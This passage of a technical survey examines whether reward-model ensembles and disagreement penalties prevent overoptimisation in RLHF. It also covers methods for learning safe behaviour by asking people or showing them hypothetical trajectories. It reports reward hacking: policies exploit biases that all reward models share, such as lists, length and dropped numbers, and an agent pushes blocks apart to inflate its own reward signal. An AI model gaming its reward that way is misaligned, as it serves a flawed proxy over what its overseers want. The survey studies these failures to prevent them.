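A model that is right on 80 of 100 comparisons scores 0.37 if it is confident on 40 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones. If it is confident on half of each (40 correct and 10 wrong), its confidence contains no information about whether it is right, and the score falls to 0.20. But if it is confident on all 100, it scores 0.40. The score therefore rewards accuracy as well as good uncertainty estimates, so a high score doesn't by itself show that uncertainty tracks error.

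*RewardUQ* also measured calibration, partly as a safeguard against this. One measure compares predicted probabilities with how often people made each choice. Another penalises intervals that fail to contain the actual frequencies, although a model could avoid the penalty by making every interval as wide as possible. Most methods did reasonably well on both measures, but this is only mildly reassuring, because Gleave and Irving's ensemble also predicted probabilities well overall while its disagreement was only weakly related to error.

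The Bayesian linear layer, which isn't an ensemble, scored highest in most settings, but the small networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The size of the pretrained model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that kept the model fixed improved considerably when it had already learned from about 26 million preference comparisons. With a general-purpose model, the methods that adjusted it did better. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

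In the two fixed-model methods, the fixed model's features thus mattered most, and varying the small networks on top does not change those features. Features that describe what people care about improve both the rewards and the uncertainty estimates. If the features omit something, every small network lacks it too.

### When people themselves disagree

Noise in people's answers makes it harder to test whether disagreement tracks error. If 70% of people prefer one response, a perfect reward model still fails to predict 30% of their answers. Error measured against single answers is therefore high on contested questions, even when the reward models agree on the correct probabilities. Gleave and Irving avoided this problem by measuring error against known probabilities. They also found that noise varied a lot between summaries and was often large enough to obscure the uncertainty that comes from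 lack of knowledge, which may be why asking about 50–50 pairs did not help.

Some reward models try to separate variation in people's judgements from lack of knowledge. Each of Lou and colleagues' three models predicts a mean and a standard deviation for ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. The standard deviation is meant to represent the variation in judgements, and the gaps between the models' predictions the lack of knowledge. The separation was imperfect, because the predicted standard deviation also rose on the arithmetic problems, where the uncertainty came from lack of knowledge.

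Lou and colleagues trained on ratings, which fix the scale of the reward. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons alone don't. They assume that people's valuations of a response follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that someone prefers response 1 is then

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

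where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Tripling every r and every s leaves this probability unchanged. With standard deviations of 1 and a gap of 1 between the means, 76% of people prefer the better response, and the same is true with standard deviations of 3 and a gap of 3. Two ensemble members could fit every comparison perfectly and still disagree about the size of the gap by a factor of three. More comparisons would not reduce this disagreement, and it would say nothing about which member was wrong.

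Fang and colleagues solve the problem by adding two coarse labels per response, which record whether it exceeds a low threshold and a high one, for example −1 and 1.

| Response | Above −1 | Above 1 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 98% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

A 50–50 split between A and B doesn't reveal that opinions about A vary twice as much as opinions about B. The threshold labels do, because 84% of people place A above the low threshold and 98% place B above it, so the average opinions of A and B are one and two standard deviations above that threshold. These labels also give every ensemble member the same zero point and scale, which makes their rewards directly comparable.

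In simulations with a known answer, the labels helped the model recover both the means and the standard deviations. The evidence from real data is harder to interpret. In one dataset where several people had judged each pair, a version with threshold labels from a language model reached 80.4% accuracy on a standard benchmark, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On a second benchmark it did slightly worse, at 58.2% compared with 59.3%. The threshold labels came from other AI models rather than people, so some of the gain may come from those models' knowledge. Any mistakes in the labels would also affect every member trained on them.

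### A map of labels, disagreement and error

A direct test would measure the number of labels, the disagreement among the reward models and the error of the learned reward for the same states. Published studies appear to cover only parts of this. Zanger and colleagues compared how often states were visited with disagreement, but their rewards came from the environment. McKinney and colleagues compared learned rewards with true ones but did not report disagreement. Gleave and Irving compared disagreement with error without counting nearby labels.

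A gridworld would make the test easy, since the true reward is known. McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid would suit the test well because the agents avoid half of the grid. The experimenter would repeat the labelling many times with fresh answers, train a new resampled ensemble each time, and put all the rewards on one scale. If resampling works as intended, the variance between members matches the variance of the ensemble's mean over the repetitions. In a cell without systematic bias, a typical member's squared error should then be about twice the variance between members.

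If this ratio stays near two from the well-labelled cells to the frontier, disagreement is a reliable guide to error. If it rises as labels become scarcer, the models share a bias in the regions where disagreement is supposed to indicate error. Researchers could identify which design choices cause the bias by comparing models that receive coordinates with models that receive images, and models trained from scratch with models that share a pretrained network.

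Language models have no known true reward, so researchers often use a stronger model's scores instead. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in those scores looks exactly like an error shared by all the reward models, and that it doesn't change their disagreement. If the shared error has a variance of 0.1 and the stronger model's noise has a variance of 0.3, the shared error's measured variance is 0.4. Measuring the errors against two independent judges and taking the covariance between the two sets of measurements recovers the true 0.1, because the judges' noise cancels on average. The judges should be of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate language model, since two similar models may make the same mistakes.

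## Whether penalising disagreement prevents overoptimisation in language models

In a language model, a prompt paired with a response corresponds to a cell in a gridworld, and the reward model scores the pair. People usually compare responses that the model wrote before it was trained on the learned reward. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those at the frontier, which the starting model would hardly ever have written and nobody has judged. The optimizer's curse is one reason that training often ends in overoptimisation, where quality falls while the learned reward still rises.

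The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning trains the model itself, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Researchers measure how far either method has moved from the starting model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become, averaged over the responses the system now gives. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for n = 2, 3.2 for n = 64 and 8.4 for n = 12,500.

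PPO usually includes a penalty for this drift, so the model trains on

R(q, a) − β log(π(a|q) / π₀(a|q)),

where R is the learned reward for response a to prompt q, and π and π₀ are the response's probabilities under the current and starting models. A response that has become 1,000 times likelier loses 0.07 if β is 0.01 and 1.4 if β is 0.2. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps the model close to the responses on which the reward model was trained. But it is just as large for a new response that every reward model scores correctly as for one on which they disagree. A caution penalty is meant to separate the two.

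Tracking overoptimisation means judging new responses throughout training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes human evaluation as too expensive and too slow for this, and uses a language model as the judge. Many experiments instead follow a design introduced by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023, which replaces people with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels comparisons, smaller reward models learn from those labels, and the gold model then scores the results. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) justifies the substitution by the large difference in size between the gold and learned models. The design makes the true reward easy to look up, but a response counts as good whenever the gold model scores it highly, even if people would not prefer it.

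### Two early studies with different answers

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and learned reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same comparisons. The members differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the order of their training data. The researchers compared three ways to combine the members' rewards: the mean, the lowest, and the mean minus λ times the variance. They repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

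With correct labels, all three rules improved the final gold score of best-of-n by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. When some labels were flipped, the gain reached 70 to 75%. Using the mean still led to overoptimisation with these flipped labels, but the two cautious rules did not, even at n = 12,500. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small drift penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which made the final model noticeably worse.

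Coste and colleagues also measured disagreement during PPO. When they trained the language model on the ensemble's mean reward, the variance between members rose nearly threefold with correct labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones, as one would expect when a model moves away from the labelled responses. With the variance penalty, the variance rose only about 20% with noisy labels, so the penalty kept the model where the members agreed.

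Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model, like those of Coste and colleagues.

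| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of differences between members | Fine-tuning seed | Pretraining seed or fine-tuning seed |
| Source of preference labels | Gold model, with 0% or 25% flipped | People |
| Judge of the results | The same gold model | A larger reward model trained on the same data, and a separate language model |
| Largest n in best-of-n | 12,500 | 64 |

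Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to choose among 64 summaries of each Reddit post, the chosen summary beat one from the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Under reinforcement learning, the scores from the larger reward model used as a judge eventually fell in many runs with shared pretraining. With separate pretraining, they fell only when the ensemble members were the smallest models. The language model used as a second judge, which had not trained on the preference data, detected more overoptimisation than the larger reward model did, so a judge trained on the same data as the ensemble can apparently make some of the same mistakes.

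Several faults remained with every ensemble. In the chat task, about 8% of the responses that people had compared were lists, but after training on the ensemble's mean, about 50% of the model's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but the summaries less useful. All the members rewarded these changes, so their disagreement did not reveal the faults. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the model to outputs where all the members' extrapolations err in the same direction.

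The gold-model design was unlikely to reveal such faults, because it treats the gold model's preferences as correct even if that model overrates lists. Random label flips also differ from human mistakes. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the response the gold model prefers still wins 75% of its comparisons, whatever its length or format, whereas hurried annotators may consistently favour long or copied text. Coste and colleagues therefore showed that penalising disagreement works against errors that vary between ensemble members, and Eisenstein and colleagues showed that human preference data also produce errors that the members share.

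The two studies also differ on whether cautious ways of combining members' rewards work better than averaging them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and that using the lowest member's reward generally did worse than the alternatives. Cautious rules did slightly better only for the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Coste and colleagues' main best-of-n results came from members with just 44 million parameters, and the mean failed there only when labels were noisy. Both sets of results make sense if a caution penalty helps mainly when members' errors are too large to remove by averaging over five members.

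### Making the drift penalty depend on uncertainty

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, changed the drift penalty rather than the reward. They trained ten reward models identically and found that the models' scores for one factual answer, about who created Superman, varied widely. They illustrate the problem with a choice among three options, where the worst option has the most uncertain estimate, which happens to be the highest. A revised version of the paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, simulates this choice many times. In 39% of the simulations, a policy that ignored the uncertainty did worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% for a policy that allowed for it.

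Their method multiplies the drift penalty for each response by σ², the variance of the members' rewards, so the model trains on

R(q, a) − σ²(q, a) log(π(a|q) / π₀(a|q)).

Moving towards an uncertain response then costs more than moving the same distance towards a well-understood one. The paper gives the optimal policy as proportional to π₀ exp(R/(βσ²)), where β sets the overall strength of the penalty. This can't be right in general, because adding 1 to every reward changes the formula's answer but not the problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives

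π = π₀ exp((R − μ)/(βσ²) − 1),

where μ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose two responses have equal estimated rewards and equal starting probabilities, but variances of 1 and 4. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the more certain response 74% of the probability. The method therefore acts as a caution penalty even when the estimated rewards are the same.

Banerjee and Gopalan also prove that a closely related policy is no more likely than an ordinary one to end up worse than the starting model. The proof assumes that every reward estimate has an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. A small example shows how much the result depends on the errors averaging zero. Suppose an easy prompt and a hard prompt each have two responses whose true rewards differ by 1. The estimated gap has a standard deviation of 1 for the easy prompt and 3 for the hard one. Ordinary optimisation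 shifts probability in proportion to each estimated gap, while the variance-aware version first divides the gap by its variance.

| Average estimated gap, easy prompt | Average estimated gap, hard prompt | Chance of a worse policy, ordinary | Chance of a worse policy, variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26% | 15% |
| −1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |

In the lower row, all the reward models make the same mistake about the easy prompt. Because they agree, the variance-aware method relies more heavily on that prompt, so penalising disagreement makes the outcome worse.

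In the main test, the experimenters trained 80 copies of the small language model GPT-2 with each method, using an ensemble of ten reward models. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The share of copies that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%, while average quality did not change significantly. The risk was also lower in six further comparisons, in which a language model gave each response a range of scores. Training used random scores from that range, and the middle of the range counted as the true reward, so the errors averaged zero by design, as the proof requires.

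Part of the improvement may have come from a stronger drift penalty. The ordinary version multiplies the penalty by 1, while this method multiplies it by the variance, which is 133 for a range 40 points wide. A useful comparison would be a fixed multiplier with the same average, which would restrain the model about as much without using any information about which responses are uncertain. The simulations in the 2024 version suggest that this information matters. The method cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.13 to 0.04 when the variances ranged from 3 to 100, but only from 0.14 to 0.12 when they ranged from 70 to 100.

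### One formula for several penalties

Designers have mostly chosen between the mean, the lowest reward and a variance penalty by trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one principle. They imagine an adversary who can replace the ensemble's distribution of rewards with a less favourable one, but who pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The reward that remains after the adversary's best choice is

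−β log(average of exp(−rₖ/β)),

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the members' rewards. When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing and the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest member. If the rewards are normally distributed, the formula reduces exactly to the mean minus σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β as in the drift penalty, which would leave the designer with one setting to choose instead of two.

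Three of the ensembles that served earlier to compare caution rules show how this works.

| Members' rewards | Mean | Formula, β = 1 | Formula, β = 0.1 | Mean − σ²/(2β), β = 0.1 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.42 | −3.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, −1.3 | 0.30 | −0.12 | −1.14 | −3.70 | −1.30 |

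Unlike the full formula, the variance version can score a response below its lowest score from any member. At β = 0.1, it gives −3.20 to a response that no member scores below 0.4. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the variance version as a default, because a handful of members is too few to estimate the rest of the distribution. In practice β can be smaller still. Coste and colleagues' PPO runs worked well with a drift penalty of 0.01, for which the default λ would be 50. They measured the benefit of the variance penalty with λ = 0.1, and a penalty 500 times as strong would probably stop the model from learning much. Hahami and colleagues allow for a different β in each role and say that the default requires uncertainty estimates of the right size, but they report no experiments.

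Reversing the signs in the same derivation gives an optimistic version, in which uncertainty adds an exploration bonus of σ²/(2β) to the mean reward. The mathematics alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent should seek out disagreement or avoid it, because that depends on whether one starts by assuming an adversary.

### How errors grow with the search

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much an ensemble can overrate the response it selects. Let v be the variance of the error in the ensemble's mean reward. If large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution, the ensemble overrates the response it selects from K candidates by at most √(2v log K) on average, not counting any error that is the same for all responses to the prompt. The selected response's true quality is below that of the best candidate by at most twice that amount.

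With five members, errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between members, v is 0.6. The limit on overrating is 1.8 for the best of 16 responses and 3.4 for the best of 12,500. If the errors were independent, v would be 0.2 and the limits would be 1.1 and 1.9. The limit grows slowly as the number of responses increases. It also holds when the search adapts to earlier scores, provided the errors remain equally well behaved. Afrin and Shihab note that this condition can fail when the language model trains against the ensemble, which is the case that matters most for overoptimisation.

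They tested several rules on school mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models were used to choose among them. Perfect selection would have solved 37% of the problems. Selecting by the mean reward solved 10.0%, while the lowest-member rule and an uncertainty penalty each solved 10.8%, a difference well within chance. The best single reward model solved 7.5%. On average, the five single models did significantly worse than the full ensemble, by 2.8 percentage points. Again, most of the benefit came from averaging. Because there were so few correct answers to find, the test could easily have missed a modest advantage for the cautious rules. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a caution penalty to best-of-n on similar problems, using an uncertainty estimate designed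 to recognise unfamiliar responses.

### Intervals around a single reward

An ensemble multiplies the computation needed to score each response. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead train one reward model to predict a range for each response's rating. Their method, UARM, checks the ranges against held-out ratings and adjusts them until they contain the true rating at least 90% of the time. It then uses the width of each range in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt, encourages those with above-average rewards and discourages the rest.

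In one of their examples, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A helpful response scores 8, while a padded, heavily formatted one gets a spurious 20. The average of the four responses is 9, so GRPO mildly discourages the helpful response and strongly encourages the padded one. UARM multiplies each response's effect by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of that response),

where the noise variance comes from the width of the range. With a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 36, the response has a tenth of its usual effect.

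Pan and colleagues tested how well the widths of UARM's ranges identify reliable predictions. On a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the mean squared error was 0.61 for a random half of the responses, 0.43 for the half on which an ensemble was most certain, and 0.39 for the half with UARM's narrowest ranges. Some of these gains may come from better predictions, not just better selection. The experiments measured only reward prediction, and Pan and colleagues leave a fuller evaluation of language-model training to future work. The 90% guarantee covers only new responses of the same kind as the data used to adjust the ranges, and they acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable as the model moves away from that data.

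Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) note another weakness in *Range-GRPO*: UARM can shrink a response's effect but not reverse it. The helpful tip is still below the average of 9, so training still discourages it. Their method compares responses in pairs and gives less weight to pairs with wide ranges. In their example, three responses have ranges centred on 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, and true rewards of 0.54, 0.56 and 0.40. The range around 0.65 is the widest. Ordinary training slightly discourages the response at 0.53, even though it has the highest true reward. With the pairwise weights, training slightly encourages it, but still encourages the response at 0.65 much more.

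Lee and colleagues also readjust the ranges during training by giving more weight to held-out responses that resemble what the model now writes. Average accuracy on reasoning problems was 5.2% higher in relative terms than with the best competing method, and 7.0% higher on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The readjustment assumes that the held-out data include some responses like the new ones, and that a response that receives a given assessment from the judge is as likely to be good as before. If the model learns to write bad responses that the judge assesses favourably, the second assumption fails and the ranges can be narrow and wrong.

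### A test with human judges

These results support using several reward models instead of one, preferably pretrained separately. They support also penalising disagreement when labels are noisy, reward models are small or optimisation is strong. They give little reason to expect the penalty to stop a language model from exploiting a preference for lists or length that all the reward models have learned. It is unclear whether shared or unshared errors matter more at the frontier, because none of these experiments had people judge the trained models' responses as optimisation increased.

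*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) comes closest. It uses responses rated by several people to predict how human-judged quality will change as a system favours responses with higher learned rewards. The predicted gain is A√d + Bd, where d is the KL divergence from the original system, A measures how closely the learned reward follows the ratings, and a negative B means the gains are levelling off. For summaries, translations and stories, these predictions were more accurate than those of simple alternatives. But Choi and colleagues checked them only up to d = 0.10, which is less than choosing the better of two responses can produce. Overoptimisation usually appears at much larger values of d.

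A decisive experiment would use one set of human comparisons to train language models on a single reward model, on an ensemble's mean, and on that mean minus a penalty for disagreement. It would test ensembles whose members share pretraining and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. It would also include a model with a stronger fixed drift penalty, to check whether penalising disagreement does more than slow training down. At several levels of drift, people who had not provided the original labels would compare the models' responses without knowing which model wrote them, and with enough time to check facts. Detecting a 55% preference for one model over another with 80% probability takes about 800 independent comparisons, so the experiment would be expensive but feasible.

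If people's ratings fell for the model trained on the mean reward but held up at the same drift for the model trained with the disagreement penalty, the penalty would be preventing overoptimisation. If ratings fell together for both models while the reward models still agreed, the reward models would share the same errors, and a larger penalty would not help.

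## Whether the agent must enter unfamiliar states to learn about them

An exploration bonus such as RUNE's adds the disagreement between reward models to the agent's reward, and a caution penalty subtracts the same quantity. Suppose a frontier cell holds either a goal or lava. Two of four reward models give it +1 and the other two give it −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.15. A familiar cell is worth 0.6. With a bonus of one standard deviation, the frontier cell scores 1.15 and the agent goes there, but with a penalty of the same size it scores −1.15 and the agent chooses the familiar cell.

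Neither score depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistake, whether it can ask a person, or how long it will use what it learns. Suppose that a goal and lava are equally likely and that one visit reveals which it is. The agent then goes to the better cell in every remaining episode. Asking a person who knows the answer costs 0.5 in lost time. The expected total rewards are:

| Episodes left | Stay with the familiar cell | Enter, lava ends one episode | Enter, lava destroys the agent | Ask first |
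|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 6 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 60 | 79.2 | 49.5 | 79.5 |

With one episode left, the agent should stay, because it has no time to use what it learns. With ten or more left, entering is better than staying if lava ends only one episode, but never if lava destroys the agent. Asking is better than either when ten or more episodes remain. If the penalty for asking were more than 0.8, though, an agent that could recover from lava would do better to enter.

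An agent that doesn't know the odds is worse off. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. No learning rule can guarantee a good result without a further assumption. Most research assumes that the agent can recover from any error, and some assumes that it knows the dangers in advance.

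Plaut and colleagues assume instead that the agent can ask a mentor what to do in its current state, and it does so when that state is unlike those it has seen before. They prove that the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero. They compare the agent with a mentor who began in the same state, so falling into lava counts against the agent permanently. Under some earlier guarantees, that agent would count as successful as long as it did as well as it could after falling in.

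The guarantee takes effect slowly when states have many dimensions. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions and T is the number of steps. Reducing it to a tenth takes a million steps in two dimensions and 10²² steps in ten. The agent also needs a measure of similarity under which similar states call for similar actions. Distance on a grid would not work if a goal and lava can be in neighbouring cells.

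### Inventing behaviour for people to judge

A mentor can advise only on the state the agent has reached. Leike and Reddy (2019) point out in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* that most reward learning has the same restriction, because the agent has to visit an unsafe state before anyone can label it. Their method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation"), avoids this by showing people behaviour that never happened. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) give the full account in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*.

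ReQueST first learns a model of the environment from recordings of random movement or of a person acting safely. The model predicts where each action leads. ReQueST then uses it to generate hypothetical trajectories, a person labels every step, and an ensemble of reward models learns from the labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied with the learned reward. The agent acts only after that, using the environment model to plan ahead.

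Four query rules determine which trajectories the system invents. The last column describes the clips they produced in a car-racing game.

| Quantity to maximise | Purpose | Resulting clip |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between reward models | Find informative labels | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | Expose rewards that are wrongly high | The car follows the road around a bend |
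| Negative of predicted reward | Find unsafe states | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty | Cover a wide range of states | The car stays still |

The system measures disagreement as the average KL divergence between each member's predicted label and the ensemble's average prediction, which equals the information gain used to choose comparisons. It adjusts the actions by gradient ascent to raise the sum of the chosen quantity and λ times the logarithm of the trajectory's probability under the environment model. Increasing λ makes the trajectories more realistic but less informative. Leike and Reddy report that the best balance varied between tasks.

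### A trap on the far side of the goal

The main test of safety used a two-dimensional square with a goal region and a trap region. During training the agent started in the lower left corner, and in the test it started in the upper right, near the trap. A simulated user provided the labels, and the experimenters ran three random seeds. The baselines learned from trajectories that the agent collected in the training environment, either by moving at random or by maximising the learned reward.

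ReQueST's reward model learned the boundaries of both regions accurately, whereas the baselines never learned about the trap. Their agents had found the goal from the lower left and had no reason to go farther, so their reward models wrongly extended the goal's high reward into the region beyond it. For a one-dimensional example of this error, suppose the labels are 0, 0, 0 and 1 at positions 1 to 4, and an unlabelled trap lies at position 8. A straight line fitted to the labels predicts a reward of 1.9 at the trap. If the person also labels one invented visit to the trap as −1, the prediction there falls to −0.6.

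In the test environment, ReQueST's agent reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of attempts and almost never crashed; in the rest, it apparently did neither. The baselines never reached the goal and crashed in 70% to 90% of attempts. ReQueST had no advantage when the training and test conditions matched, which suggests it helps mainly when the agent must later act somewhere its own experience would not have covered.

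The queries also show that disagreement is not always largest at the outskirts. Queries chosen for disagreement clustered at the boundaries of the goal and the trap, while queries chosen for novelty were in the corners. Once people have labelled points across the whole square, reward models can agree on the middle of the trap but still place its edge in slightly different positions. Disagreement is then highest where the reward changes, even if there are many labels nearby.

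This test left out the hardest part of the method, because the experimenters programmed the environment model by hand and each query showed a single "jump" instead of a path. In the car-racing game, the system had to learn its environment model from images. The agent scored up to about 1,700, compared with less than 1,000 for the baselines, but some of the invented clips were incomprehensible. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that the random exploration used to build such a model may be unsafe. If a robot has to wander at random near a ditch before it can imagine driving into one, it may drive into the ditch while gathering data for the model.

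### The same method with human labels

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random exploration with careful human play. The agent has to eat three apples in a simulated arena without walls, where falling off the edge counts as unsafe. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall, which produced about 15,000 recordings. A neural network learned from these to predict what the agent would see next.

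Labelling took only ten more hours. A contractor watched invented clips and drew a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the bottom of the scale if it came too close to the edge. The first 500 clips used random actions, and the next 200 maximised or minimised the predicted reward. Rahtz and colleagues did not choose clips by disagreement, so their results support learning from invented behaviour but don't show whether an ensemble helps select it.

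| Agent | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer in training than with standard reinforcement learning |
| Standard reinforcement learning with the true reward | 3 | More than 900 before it learned not to fall |
| Random movement | 1 | In about half of test episodes |

All of ReQueST's falls during training were mistakes by the contractors. When the experimenters removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the environment model and collected new labels, the agent was about as safe as before. It stayed away from the edge because the contractors had given low rewards to positions near it.

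Some dangers have no such margin between safe and unsafe states. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a single slip could break the cup. They suggest recording plastic cups being dropped, in the hope that the model will generalize to porcelain.

A second arena shows that visiting a bad state doesn't always teach the agent to avoid it. The agent received its reward through the distance between two red blocks, so pushing them apart gave it a high reward until the end of the episode. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart and barely collected apples, because the corrupted signal hid the reward for eating them. ReQueST was the only method that succeeded at the task, since its reward came from a person's judgement of invented clips.

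Its main weakness was the environment model. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to draw a reward of 0 when a clip was too blurry to follow. This is a reasonable default, but it makes states that the model predicts poorly look harmless. An ensemble trained on such labels could agree on a reward of 0 for those states, although nobody had judged what would really happen in them.

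The model was also too inaccurate to use for testing the finished agent before release, so Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by letting agents act in the actual arena. Choosing settings this way would defeat the purpose if a fall could destroy a real robot.

Newer environment models have the same problem. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies entirely inside a model that predicts video, and notes that errors build up because each prediction starts from earlier imperfect ones. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a serious error, a 100-step plan, the length Rahtz and colleagues used, would have no serious errors only 37% of the time. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for such models, concludes that good results in a learned simulator do not justify using a robot without supervision.

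### Letting a person steer the imagined agent

ReQueST can keep a person waiting for a long time while it optimises new trajectories after each round of labels. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), the person instead drives a simulated car inside the learned model for a few minutes, and can leave the road or hit another car without damage. The system then draws pairs of segments from these drives at random, and the person says which is better and whether safety was the reason.

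That reason changes the label used to fit the Bradley-Terry model. In one suggested setting, the preferred segment gets a label of 0.75 for an ordinary preference and 1 if the other segment is unsafe. A label of 0.75 fits best when the segments' total rewards differ by log 3, or about 1.1. A label of 1 keeps pushing the totals apart, so unsafe driving can end up with a much lower reward than merely slow driving.

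In experiments with real users, steering by hand took much less computing time than the other ways of producing trajectories and sometimes led to better driving. Adding safety reasons could make the car safer, but sometimes worsened its performance or other aspects of safety. A person who knows where the dangers are may therefore find informative states without an ensemble. But they are less likely to find mistakes in the learned reward that they had not thought of, which ReQueST's search for wrongly high rewards is meant to find.

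### Asking during the task

An agent can also put off its questions until an answer would affect its next move. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, start with a set of possible tasks and a policy for each. The agent keeps a probability for every task and can ask a person which of two actions is better. It calculates the expected value of the question as

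expected reward of the best choice after the answer − expected reward of the best choice now,

and asks if this exceeds a threshold c. Unlike the help action in *Learning to Be Cautious*, which always earned a fixed reward, an answer here also improves the agent's later decisions.

The frontier cell shows how this differs from asking whenever uncertainty is high. If the familiar cell is worth 0.6, a perfect answer raises the expected reward per episode from 0.6 to 0.8. If the familiar cell is worth 2, the answer doesn't increase the expected reward, because the agent would stay in the familiar cell even if the frontier cell held a goal. The reward models disagree equally about the frontier cell in both cases.

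Myers and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds of up to 15 by 15 cells, with walls, lava and a randomly placed goal that only a simulated expert could see. Agents using the method generally scored higher than agents that asked the same number of questions at random times. Agents that asked whenever the variance of the best action's estimated value exceeded a fixed threshold did much worse than those that asked at random.

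The variance was a poor signal because an agent that heads the wrong way can usually turn back. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a goal five steps away has a value of 0.951, and a two-step detour lowers this only to 0.932. The variance in the agent's estimates can therefore be almost zero even when it doesn't know where the goal is. Its beliefs change only when someone answers a question, so if it returns to a state where the variance was too low for it to ask, it acts the same way again and can go in circles until the episode ends. An agent that asks at random eventually escapes the loop.

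In a driving study with 22 people, the variance rule had the opposite fault. Participants received an average of 10.3 questions under it, 8.5 of which repeated the previous question. With the method based on the value of an answer, they received 8.2 questions and no repeats. This method's driving speed was also closer to what people wanted, off by 7.9% on average compared with 14.7% for the variance rule. Participants agreed more strongly that its questions came at important moments, but they did not rate its overall driving significantly higher.

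Asking during the task avoids many questions about places the agent will never go, but the person has to answer immediately. Myers and colleagues recognise that this may be unrealistic in city driving, and suggest predicting questions several steps ahead. In the gridworlds, the agent knew where the lava was and had a policy for every possible goal, so the experiments don't show whether it would recognise a danger that none of its possible tasks included.

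### Questions that need no environment

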